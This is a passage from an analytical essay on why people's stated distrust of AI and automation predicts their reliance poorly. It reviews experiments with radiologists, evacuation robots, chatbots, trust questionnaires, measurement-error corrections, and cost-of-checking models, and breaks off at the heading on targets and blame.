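*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

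Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between labels. The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group, but wrong advice greatly reduced it under both labels. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate.

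About 28 per cent of the radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28 per cent rejected both. The rest must have accepted one of the two, so on average radiologists accepted about half the wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues call those who accepted both "susceptible", but two cases per person are too few to establish that someone is susceptible. If every radiologist had decided each case by coin toss, about a quarter would have accepted both and about a quarter would have rejected both.

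Hindsight is a smaller problem here than in the chatbot experiments, because the physicians rated the advice for each case before answering the question about the diagnosis. However, one of the four questions combined into the rating asked how much they agreed with the findings, so the rating partly recorded the decision they were about to make.

The doubt was also mild. One group of radiologists gave somewhat lower ratings than another, which is much weaker than calling a system unreliable. Treating the two labels alike was not a mistake, because the advice was the same under both. A radiologist who rejected all of CHEST-AI's advice out of a general suspicion of AI would have discarded six correct diagnoses to avoid two wrong ones.

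The radiologists' main failure was not separating right advice from wrong when deciding what to accept, even though their ratings show they noticed a difference. They rated wrong advice about a point lower than right advice, a gap twice the size of the AI label's effect, but still accepted half of the wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found something similar. Where ratings and behaviour differed, the ratings usually matched the quality of the advice more closely. In both experiments, people had reasonably good grounds for their stated doubts but acted on them too little.

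Physicians may not consistently hold the lower opinion of AI advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment that used only correct advice, physicians rated advice labelled as AI higher than advice labelled as human.

### Robots in a fire and at a locked door

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. It led half of them there directly and the other half by a roundabout route. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, all 26 followed the robot's directions toward an exit at the back of the building instead of using a nearby doorway marked with exit signs.

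Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the volunteers said they trusted the robot, though 13 of them had seen it lose its way before they followed it. Some explained their choice by citing the robot's sign, which lit up during the alarm and read "Emergency Guide Robot". The 13 acted against the evidence they had seen a few minutes earlier but in line with their stated trust, so the main experiment is better evidence of misplaced trust than of a gap between stated trust and reliance.

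The volunteers gave these accounts after the evacuation, and people who have just followed a robot may prefer to say they trusted it. Wagner also lists low scores for realism and notes that few volunteers noticed the exit sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) reports other explanations the researchers considered, including politeness and a belief that following the robot was part of the experiment. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

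Following the robot to a working exit was not much of a mistake. But in a small follow-up with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most of them still didn't leave by the door they had come in through. The researchers could get people to stop following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself, and even then some continued.

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) provides a better example of people voicing fear of a machine and then doing what it asked. A small remote-controlled robot at the locked doors of Harvard University dormitories asked passers-by to let it in or out. Eight individuals and seven groups said it might be a bomb, but seven of the individuals and six of the groups helped it anyway. That is 87 per cent, compared with 58 per cent across all 72 encounters.

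Some people may have voiced this fear at the door, but others may have mentioned it only in the interview afterwards. Interviewers asked those who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, and asked those who had refused why they had done so. Helpers were therefore prompted to list every worry, even passing ones, while refusers could give a single reason. This difference may partly explain why people who mentioned a bomb helped more often than average. Letting the robot in was a mistake by the standard of the dormitories' security rules, though the robot was harmless. The robot was also asking politely for a favour, which people may find harder to refuse than a diagnosis is to reject.

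### Praising advice and ignoring it

People also neglect good advice. Love and colleagues note that in studies of advice on numerical estimates, the average weight of advice is typically about 0.3. They also describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs preferred their own judgement to that of a more accurate automated aid. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a forecasting algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same mistake. Researchers call this reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion".

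Someone who loses trust in an algorithm and stops using it is acting consistently, even if they would have done better with it, so this kind of aversion doesn't necessarily involve a gap between trust and reliance. In a reverse gap, people think well of a system's advice and still don't take it.

A mild mismatch between stated trust and reliance appears in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. About half the people with a human adviser believed that they were talking to an AI. They rated the frequency of wrong statements at 2.8 out of 7 for advisers who had always argued for the right answer and 4.0 for those who had done so half the time. Yet they were hardly more willing to follow the better advisers on the final question (51 against 45 per cent). Some of that reluctance was reasonable, because the human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations even when their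 assigned answer was true.

The third experiment, which involved AI advice, offers a clearer case. Half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. In one group, the hint was right on the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer each time. Among students whose answer the hint contradicted, 32 per cent adopted it on the first question and 28 per cent on the fourth, after it had been right three times. In the final survey, students with a helpful adviser, whether a hint or a chatbot, rated it as more reliable than students with an unhelpful one did.

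These students rated the hints comparatively well but rejected about seven in ten of those that would have corrected them. They had been very sure of their own answers, with an average confidence of 87 per cent on these questions, and the hints were bare statements with no argument to consider. Like the students with chatbots, they rated their adviser only after making all their decisions. On the fifth and last question the hint was wrong for the first time, and 25 per cent followed it, compared with 67 per cent of the students whose chatbot had the same perfect record until then.

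## How much of the gap comes from the way trust is measured?

The students in the chatbot and hint experiments rated their adviser once, at the end, while the researchers recorded their behaviour question by question. Measures this different can give conflicting results even when everyone's behaviour matches their trust. Suppose the housing office surveys its staff in January about "AI tools". The officer has just caught a chatbot inventing a court ruling, so she gives a low score. In October her managers compare that score with how often she confirmed the housing tool's recommendations, and conclude that she relies on something she distrusts, though she may have trusted the housing tool all along.

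There are other reasons to suspect that the gap is partly a product of the measurements. People filling in trust questionnaires mostly rate what a system is like, not whether they would act on its output. A reliance score from a dozen decisions depends partly on luck. People who all use the same tool may differ too little for a strong correlation to appear, and some may exaggerate their doubts because scepticism sounds responsible. If these faults were serious enough, they could make a strong link between trust and reliance look like the correlation of .25 that Spillner and colleagues found.

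Weak links between questionnaires and behaviour are also common where no machine is involved. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) describes Wicker's 1969 review of 42 studies, in which attitudes and behaviour correlated at .15 on average and rarely above .30. Patton's average correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it is also .15. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which people's reports of their own self-control correlated at only .10 with performance on laboratory tests of mental control. Either people often act against their attitudes, or the usual ways of comparing the two underestimate the link.

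### Asking about the same thing

In a study published in 1934, LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. They visited 250 establishments, and only one refused to serve them. When he later wrote to the same places, 118 of the 128 that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. But his letter asked about Chinese guests in general, while the staff had dealt with one particular couple in person.

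Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, developed a general principle from this kind of mismatch. An attitude and a behaviour each have a target, an action, a context and a time. They reviewed the available research and found strong relationships between attitude and behaviour only where the two measures shared at least the target and the action. Armitage and Christian give an example from 1979, in which women's use of the contraceptive pill correlated at .08 with their general attitude to contraception and at .57 with a more specific attitude. They also cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Kraus of eight studies that had varied how well the questions matched the behaviour. Across those studies, specific attitudes predicted specific behaviours significantly better than general attitudes did.

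A well-matched question for the housing officer could be "Do you trust this tool's refusals of self-employed applicants enough to confirm them this week without opening the accounts?" Her answer would probably predict her conduct better than her opinion of "AI tools" would. However, because the question is so close to the behaviour, she would partly be forecasting what she will do, so her answer would measure intention as well as trust. If stated trust predicts reliance only when the question describes the act of relying, a general expression of distrust is still weak evidence of how someone will behave.

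Even intentions predict behaviour imperfectly. Armitage and Christian report an average correlation of .53 between the two in one review. In a later review of 185 studies, a model that combined people's intentions with their sense of control over the behaviour accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Good matching can therefore produce much stronger links than .15, but it is unlikely to remove the gap altogether.

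### Polls on distrust and use

The claim that most people distrust AI and most people use it often comes from opinion polls. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026, and 51 per cent had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about. Asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI, 49 per cent said only some of the time and 27 per cent said hardly ever. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

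If 51 per cent of adults have used AI for research and 76 per cent have little trust in its information, at least 27 per cent must belong to both groups. But they need not be inconsistent. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right only some of the time may use it to find leads and then check them elsewhere. The poll also counts anyone who has ever used AI for research, including someone who tried it once and gave up because the answer was wrong.

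The mismatch is greater in Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). In a July 2026 survey of politically competitive congressional districts, 65 per cent viewed AI companies unfavourably. The figure for use, 77 per cent, comes from a national survey seven months earlier. The first figure also measures opinion of AI companies, while the second measures use of AI. A person can dislike a company's politics and still think its product accurate, much as the insurance customer described by Paaßen and colleagues could doubt the insurer's motives without doubting its arithmetic.

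Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 US adults from July and August 2026, measures use and trust with different actions. Some 72 per cent had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Someone can consistently use a chatbot to draft a letter and oppose letting one decide on parole. The survey also found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, but people can worry about the technology's effects without doubting a particular answer.

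An Ipsos survey comes closer to a matched question. *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three AI users described themselves in roughly those words. Only 29 per cent said they trusted the AI and so didn't check its work. The other 71 per cent don't necessarily check, because the statement combines a behaviour with a reason for it. Someone who never checks because they have no time could also disagree.

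*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey in 37 countries, in which people who used AI more often generally trusted its results more. Daily users tended to trust it to provide accurate information. The survey cannot establish whether trust leads to use or the reverse, and it covers only trust in accuracy. Still, it suggests that comparing national percentages for trust and use is a poor way to judge how the two relate in individuals.

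All these usage figures are also self-reported, and fairly coarse. When Gallup tested its questions, it found that "daily" use was too broad a category, because people who used AI once a day differed strongly from those who used it many times a day. More importantly, none of the polls observed anyone deciding whether to accept an answer, so they can show that people with doubts about AI still use it, but not that those people accept wrong output or fail to check it.

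### What trust scales measure

Experiments do record such decisions, so the quality of the trust questionnaire matters more there. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used one in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are meant to express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system", though one of them is "I am familiar with the system". Researchers usually reverse the scores for the first five and average all 12.

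The statements are all about the system, but none describes an action such as accepting a recommendation or leaving an alarm unchecked. By Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, the scale should therefore be a mediocre predictor of reliance. Its development also has some weaknesses. According to George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales, the original paper did not define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues tested single words, then wrote statements from them without explaining how, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The scale meets 6 of the database's 13 criteria for good development.

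Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because ratings of the two correlated at about −.95. Scharowski and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system worked well and the other failed. For example, the failing chatbot said that the sky was brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

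A single-factor model, in which one underlying attitude explains all 12 answers, fitted badly. It scored .157 on a standard measure of misfit, which should be below .06. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored .103, which is better but still too high, although two other measures of fit were satisfactory. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. Much of that correlation comes from combining ratings of good and bad systems, because better systems raise trust and lower distrust. The correlation among people who saw equally good systems should be only about −.5, based on the published effects of system quality.

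If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, the average of all 12 answers hides useful information. An officer who trusts the tool on salaried applicants and distrusts it on self-employed ones could get the same middling score as a new colleague who has no opinion yet. But the two factors may be an artefact of negative wording. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them differently, which can make them cluster together whatever they are about. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that theory supports the distinction and advise against a single score.

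McGrath and colleagues viewed the single score more favourably in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). They also found two factors and could not rule out an effect of the wording, but they judged the 12 items consistent enough to measure trust as a whole. In their first two studies, each with 270 people, participants read a short description of an AI application and rated their trust and their intention to use it. The descriptions varied in how well the system performed or how fairly it behaved. Trust, together with those differences and some facts about the participants, explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in intentions. A three-item version, which asks only whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it, worked nearly as well in two further studies.

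That 70 per cent is far above the 6 per cent of variance in reliance that a correlation of .25 represents. The two figures are not directly comparable because McGrath and colleagues varied the quality of the system and Spillner and colleagues did not. People also answered the questions about intention straight after the questions about trust, which encourages consistent answers. Nobody used a real system, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour. Still, their results make it hard to attribute the gap to careless answers on the trust scale, since the same scale predicts other answers very well.

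### A scale for one piece of advice

Kopka and colleagues tried to improve on the Jian scale by asking about a particular piece of health advice. Their scale, TAIGHA, has five trust items, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five distrust items, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". They tested it on 385 people in the UK, but calculated the correlations with reliance only for those whose first choice of care differed from the AI's.

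| Measure | Correlation with switching to the AI's answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | .37 | .22 to .50 |
| Jian scale | .26 | .10 to .40 |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −.19 | −.34 to −.03 |
| General tendency to trust technology | .09 | −.07 to .24 |

The three positive correlations follow the order the matching principle predicts, with the most specific measure highest and the most general lowest. The difference between .37 and .09 is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement over the Jian scale is less certain, since a standard test for two correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about .08.

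The new scale may also have done better partly because participants rated their trust after deciding whether to switch. A person who had just followed the advice had reason to say they felt comfortable following it. Even with this scale, the correlation is .37, so trust accounts for only 14 per cent of the variance in switching.

Stated distrust was a weaker predictor than stated trust, even though the two scores correlated at −.78 in the whole sample. If the correlation were as strong among the people who could switch, using both scores would raise the explained variance only from about 14 to 16 per cent. Measuring distrust separately would have done little to close the gap in this experiment, though it may help researchers understand what people think of a system.

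### Correcting for measurement error

Even a perfectly matched question gives a weaker correlation if chance affects the scores. Psychologists call the share of variance that reflects real differences between people a measure's reliability. A reliability of .60 means that 40 per cent of the variance is noise. Charles Spearman worked out how to estimate what the correlation would be without noise:

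corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of trust × reliability of reliance)

Suppose that trust and reliance correlate at .25, and that the reliability of the scores is .90 for trust and .60 for reliance. The corrected correlation is .25 / √(.90 × .60), or about .34. Both reliabilities are illustrative, but the one for trust is close to the internal consistency that researchers find for trust scales. Scharowski and colleagues report .94 for the trust items in the Jian scale and .88 for the distrust items. The reliability for reliance is a guess, but it falls within the range of .46 to .66 that *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* gives for two common laboratory tests of attention when people repeat them after three weeks.

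Real data behave much as the formula predicts. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* used tasks with plenty of data per person and repeatedly recalculated the correlations from smaller portions of that data. As the scores became less reliable, the average correlation fell further below the one in the full data.

But this correction can explain only part of the gap. Noise could reduce a perfect correlation to .25 only if the reliance score had a reliability of about .07, which would make it almost pure chance. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* reaches a similar conclusion about the weak correlation between how much people slow down and how many more errors they make when the same task becomes harder. Correction raises that correlation from about .3 to about .5, but the paper still concludes that poor reliability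 alone cannot explain why it is so low.

Internal consistency may also overstate how dependable a trust score is, because it shows that a person's answers agree with one another on one occasion, not that they would be the same a month later. If the housing officer's opinion changes from week to week, her January score is a less reliable guide to October than .90 suggests, and the correction should be larger. The corrected figure is of little use to her managers, though. They have to predict her conduct from the noisy score they have, and the uncorrected .25 describes how well they can do that.

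### Similar people and single ratings

A correlation also shrinks when people differ little from one another. *The reliability paradox* explains why experiments are prone to this problem. Researchers like tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way, because such effects are easy to reproduce, but these tasks reveal little about how people differ. In the second chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, about nine in ten students switched on the final question, so trust could not have explained much about who switched.

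The correlation between trust and reliance can also be low because trust scores vary too little. Scharowski and colleagues showed people videos of either a good or a bad chatbot. Trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points among people who saw the same chatbot and about 1.8 when the two groups were pooled, a ratio of about 0.7. The usual correction for a narrow range is r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²)), where u is this ratio. It raises a correlation of .25 to about .35, or to about .46 if the correction for noise is applied first.

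That figure overstates how much of the gap measurement explains, because it uses a wider range of scores to estimate how trust and reliance would be related among people using systems of very different quality. The officers in the housing office all use the same tool, so their similar scores aren't a fault in the data. A manager who wants to know which of them relies on it most has only their narrow range of scores to work with.

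Another difficulty is that a single rating has to summarise many decisions. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* offers this as one reason questionnaires and laboratory tasks so often disagree. A questionnaire covers weeks or years of behaviour, while a task captures a few minutes of it, along with whatever was happening at the time.

Suppose that 180 of the housing officer's 200 files are for salaried applicants, for whom she thinks the tool works well, and 20 are for self-employed applicants, for whom she thinks it works poorly. Suppose also that her four rejections were all in the self-employed group. Then 180 of her 196 confirmations fit her opinion of the tool, and only the 16 for self-employed applicants seem to contradict it. A survey question about the tool as a whole makes the gap look much larger than it is, but asking about each group separately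 would not eliminate it.

### Answers that look good

People may also adjust their answers to make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability bias. An officer might tell her employer that she doubts the tool because admitting that she trusts it could sound lazy. In an office that has spent heavily on AI, she might hide her doubts instead. Self-reported use can also be too low or too high, since some people may be embarrassed to admit that they use AI and others that they don't.

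If everyone understated their trust by one point, the average would be too low, but the correlation with reliance would stay the same because everyone would keep their place in the ranking. The correlation weakens only if some people understate their trust more than others. So this bias could easily make a whole workforce appear to rely on something it distrusts, but it does little to explain why trust predicts so poorly which workers rely most.

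The polls allow a rough check on whether Americans are shy about admitting they use AI. People tend to be more guarded with a live interviewer than with an online form, but the telephone and online polls gave similar results. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll, 27 per cent volunteered that they had never used AI tools, so up to 73 per cent had. In the Rutgers online survey, 72 per cent said they had used one. The polls took place four months apart and asked different questions, so a small effect could be hidden, but there is no sign of a large one. Social desirability cannot distort the reliance scores in most experiments in the same way, because researchers record what participants choose rather than asking them to recall it.

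### Results that measurement cannot explain

With both corrections, the correlation rises from .25 to about .46, and the share of variance in reliance that trust explains rises from 6 to 21 per cent. In an office of 200, about 35 of the 100 less trusting officers would still be among the 100 who relied on the tool most, compared with 42 before correction. Measurement could therefore account for a substantial part of the weakness of the correlation, but even on these favourable assumptions, trust leaves about four fifths of the variance unexplained. This is close to the usual result in research on attitudes, where the model that Armitage and Christian describe leaves 73 per cent unexplained. People's reliance on machines may be about as consistent with their attitudes as the rest of their behaviour is.

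Noise also cannot explain differences between group averages, because random errors tend to cancel out across many people. Patton and Wickens found that when automation became more reliable, trust rose about twice as much as dependence, relative to the spread of each score. Noise widens that spread, which makes a change look smaller. Suppose that better automation truly raises trust and dependence by the same number of standard deviations, and that the measured rise in trust is 0.8. With measurement reliabilities of .90 for trust and .60 for dependence, the measured rise in dependence would be about 0.65. A two-to-one ratio would require a rise of 0.4, so noise at these levels would explain only part of the difference.

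The gap is harder to attribute to measurement for the students who kept following a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. Their switches were recorded, and their low ratings accurately described its performance. But the survey asked about "a real situation", and a question about the chatbot's next answer might have brought their replies closer to what they did.

Gaube and colleagues' experiment with physicians largely avoids this problem, because the physicians rated each piece of advice while diagnosing the case it concerned. The radiologists still accepted about half of the wrong advice, even though they rated it lower than the right advice.

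## Why would someone knowingly rely on a system they distrust?

Someone who calls a system unreliable is judging only the system. Their decision to use it also depends on how well they would do without it, how long it would take to check its output, and who would be blamed for a mistake. Relying on a system they doubt can therefore be sensible, or at least convenient for them, even when its mistakes harm other people.

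### Trust compared with self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray proposed that operators use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task by hand, and take over when their self-confidence is higher.

Suppose the housing officer thinks that the tool gets 65 per cent of self-employed applicants right and that she would get 55 per cent right on her own. She can honestly call the tool unreliable, since she expects it to be wrong about one time in three. But if she follows it, she can expect ten more correct decisions in every hundred than if she decided alone. If their errors are independent, the tool alone will be right in about 29 per cent of cases (.65 × .45) and she alone will be right in about 19 per cent (.35 × .55), so when they disagree, the tool will be right about 60 per cent of the time.

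Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the idea with people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 61 and 87 per cent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. That is far more than the 2 per cent or so implied by Patton's average correlation between trust and dependence, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Lee modelled the same operators over time and included their individual biases, so trust and self-confidence account for only part of the variance explained. In another of his experiments, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted, which is what the housing officer's managers would hope for.

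*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) compared 160 people's trust in a simulated facial recognition system with their confidence in themselves. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, first for 40 pairs alone and, for another 40, with the system's answers, which they knew to be right 95 per cent of the time. Before using the system, they rated their trust and their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers subtracted confidence from trust.

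This difference correlated at .32 with how much people's accuracy improved, measured as a share of the improvement available to them, while trust alone correlated at .18. Thirty participants said they did not trust the system to help them, yet their median improvement was 6.25 percentage points, compared with 10 for everyone else. Practice may explain part of these gains. Carragher and colleagues measured accuracy, which is only an indirect sign of reliance, but someone working with such an accurate system improves mainly by accepting its answers.

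Participants still relied on the system less than their own estimates justified. On average, they estimated that they had got 64 per cent of the first set right and that the system was 88 per cent accurate. They averaged 91 per cent, but would have scored 95 per cent if they had copied all its answers.

People may also use automation when they trust it less than themselves. In a warehouse simulation by Patton, students matched package codes while watching for trucks to fill up, and could turn on an alert that signaled when a truck was ready. Their self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and their trust in the alert about 5.4, but more than half turned it on at each of two opportunities. Even an imperfect alert may have been useful because it let them concentrate on the packages. In a later experiment on identifying hostile ships, trust minus self-confidence correlated at .32 with choosing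 automation. Self-confidence alone correlated almost as strongly, at −.28, so comparing it with trust added little.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found a case in which people performed worse because they followed an aid they distrusted. They had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones, first alone and then with an automated aid. The aid was right 90 per cent of the time for half the students and 70 per cent of the time for the other half. Working alone, the students told good products from faulty ones about as well as someone who is right 81 per cent of the time.

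Students with the weaker aid gave it an average trust rating of 2.5 out of 5 after training, well below the 3.5 that students in general gave their own decisions. They should have ignored it, according to Lee and Moray's account, but they followed it part of the time, and their performance fell to the equivalent of about 79 per cent. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right made no difference. Without feedback, students with the better aid relied on it too little and did not do significantly better than students working alone.

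Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel that both members should contribute. They cite an earlier study in which experts accepted about 20 per cent of novices' advice, perhaps because rejecting all of it seemed wrong. Listening to a weaker adviser can also make statistical sense, because if its errors are independent of the user's, it can help with cases the user finds hard. The students' lower scores, however, suggest that they followed the aid in the wrong cases.

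### The cost of checking

The housing officer does not have to choose between accepting a recommendation blindly and deciding the case from scratch. She can also check it. In a simple model, a check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check will reveal the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it and c is the cost of the check.

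Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of files. Opening an applicant's accounts takes the officer two minutes and reveals half the errors. Each error she misses takes her 30 minutes to handle when the applicant appeals. On average, a check saves her .10 × .50 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, which is less than the two minutes it takes. If she cares only about her own time, skipping the check is rational, even if she believes that one wrong decision in ten is far too many.

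But a wrongly refused applicant loses much more than the officer does. If the loss from each error to everyone affected is equivalent to 300 minutes, the average two-minute check saves 15 minutes. Checking all 200 files would take the officer 400 minutes and catch about 10 of the 20 errors. That would save her 300 minutes, less than she spent checking, but it would save 3,000 minutes in total.

Dividing c by d × L gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. This is about 13 per cent for the officer and about 1.3 per cent for everyone together. At any error rate between the two, the public would benefit from a check that the officer has a selfish reason to skip. This could also partly explain why stated trust predicts behaviour so poorly. If the officer's estimate of the tool's error rate rises from 4 to 12 per cent, she trusts it less, but checking still isn't worth her while.

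*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a more detailed model in which a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may still get it wrong, which usually makes checking less attractive. If correcting a file took the housing officer ten minutes, each error she caught would save her only 20 minutes, and the average return on a two-minute check would fall from 1.5 minutes to one.

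In this model, the worker and the institution place different values on success and failure, so a worker can make the best choice for themselves and leave the institution worse off than it was without AI. A small difference in how well two workers spot errors may lead one to check and the other to delegate without checking. Better AI does not always help, because it can encourage some workers to delegate too much. The argument is mathematical, so it cannot establish how common such neglect is, but it shows that neglect can occur without bias or misplaced trust. The public's interest may also differ from the institution's. For example, a housing office might lose little from a wrong refusal if few applicants appeal.

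Experiments suggest that people respond to how much effort it takes to check an AI's answer and how much they gain by checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In five studies with 731 people, they varied how difficult the maze was, how easy the AI's explanation was to follow and how much people were paid for a correct answer.

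In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where explanations saved more effort, they reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further. Overreliance also fell when the researchers offered more money for correct answers, as the model predicts when an error costs the checker more. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

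Vasconcelos and colleagues use these results to explain why AI explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question oneself, so the explanation did not make checking easier. Their own studies did not examine trust, so they are better evidence that effort affects whether people check than that it explains why people who distrust an AI fail to check it. A maze solution is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can trace the route.

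The literature review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly concludes that the most reliable way to get people to scrutinise AI answers is to make checking easier. Cited sources can do this, whereas an explanation may just make an answer feel complete. In the housing office, a link to the relevant bank statement would probably help more than a paragraph explaining why the tool had refused the application.

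Some people may check out of habit, whatever they think of the system. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises this possibility for everyday chatbots, whose answers users can quickly compare with other sources. An officer who likes the housing tool might open every applicant's accounts because she has always done so. The same paper notes that in many decision-support settings, people effectively cannot verify the output independently at the time they must decide. The chance of detection, d, is then close to zero, and even someone who strongly distrusts the system has no reason to attempt a check.

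### When there is no better option

A person may also rely on a source they doubt because the alternatives are worse or unavailable. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students who were comparing explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

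At two in the morning, the student could still have waited, searched a textbook or posted on a class forum, but these would have been slower. Other students said they trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent or did not want to bother them. One said that AI made mistakes but could be checked in private, and added, "I use it way more than I probably should."

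These students said they consulted AI, which they didn't trust, rather than the human experts they did trust. This isn't necessarily overreliance, particularly if they check the answers. But Pal and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers about their own habits, so the findings show possible motives, not how often students accept wrong answers or how common the pattern is.

*Understanding Is Key*, a paper on trust in a real-world automation system, describes research in which participants running simulated pasteurisation plants turned to the automation when they could no longer manage by hand, for example during faults. The automation was not very reliable, but using it was better than losing control of the plant. The paper also warns that an overloaded operator is likely to abandon automation whose mistakes create further work.

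### Workload and risk

The 17 military aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues also had more to do than they could easily handle. They had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and answer communications at the same time. Their use of automation did not follow their trust ratings, and they used it at similar rates whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable.

Reliance varied with the type of task. Without a prompt, the aviators automated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Tracking and resource management need continuous attention, so automating them may free people to do other things. Workload also mattered when the system prompted the aviators to turn automation on. Their workload scores averaged about 21 when they followed the prompt and 16 when they did not.

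The prompts appeared when performance on a task fell below a threshold, so aviators with a high workload may have accepted them because they could see that they were doing badly. Accepting may also have been a good decision. Task scores were about one point higher for every additional 10 per cent of the time that automation was on. But automation did not reduce the workload that aviators reported. They may have kept watching the system after handing it the work, in which case some of what the researchers recorded as reliance involved supervision.

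Higher stakes should have the opposite effect, because they raise the loss from an unnoticed error. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the system worked well. In the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove.

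| Average per driver | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust and reliance fell together, so the drivers acted on their doubts. Every driver did the low-risk drive first, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of risk. Ebinger and colleagues argue that greater familiarity would have raised trust in the second drive and so worked against their result. However, the swerving also showed drivers directly that the system was performing worse, so higher stakes alone may not explain the changes.

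The drivers could easily act on their doubts by looking up from the video or taking the wheel, and they had only one vehicle to control. An aviator who took back a task had three others to attend to. Distrust may therefore affect behaviour more when people have the time and means to act on it, but the two studies differed in too many ways to establish this. The size of the possible loss also matters. The driver of a real car would share the consequences of a crash, whereas the housing officer will not lose her home if she wrongly refuses someone else's application.

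### Targets, overrides and blame

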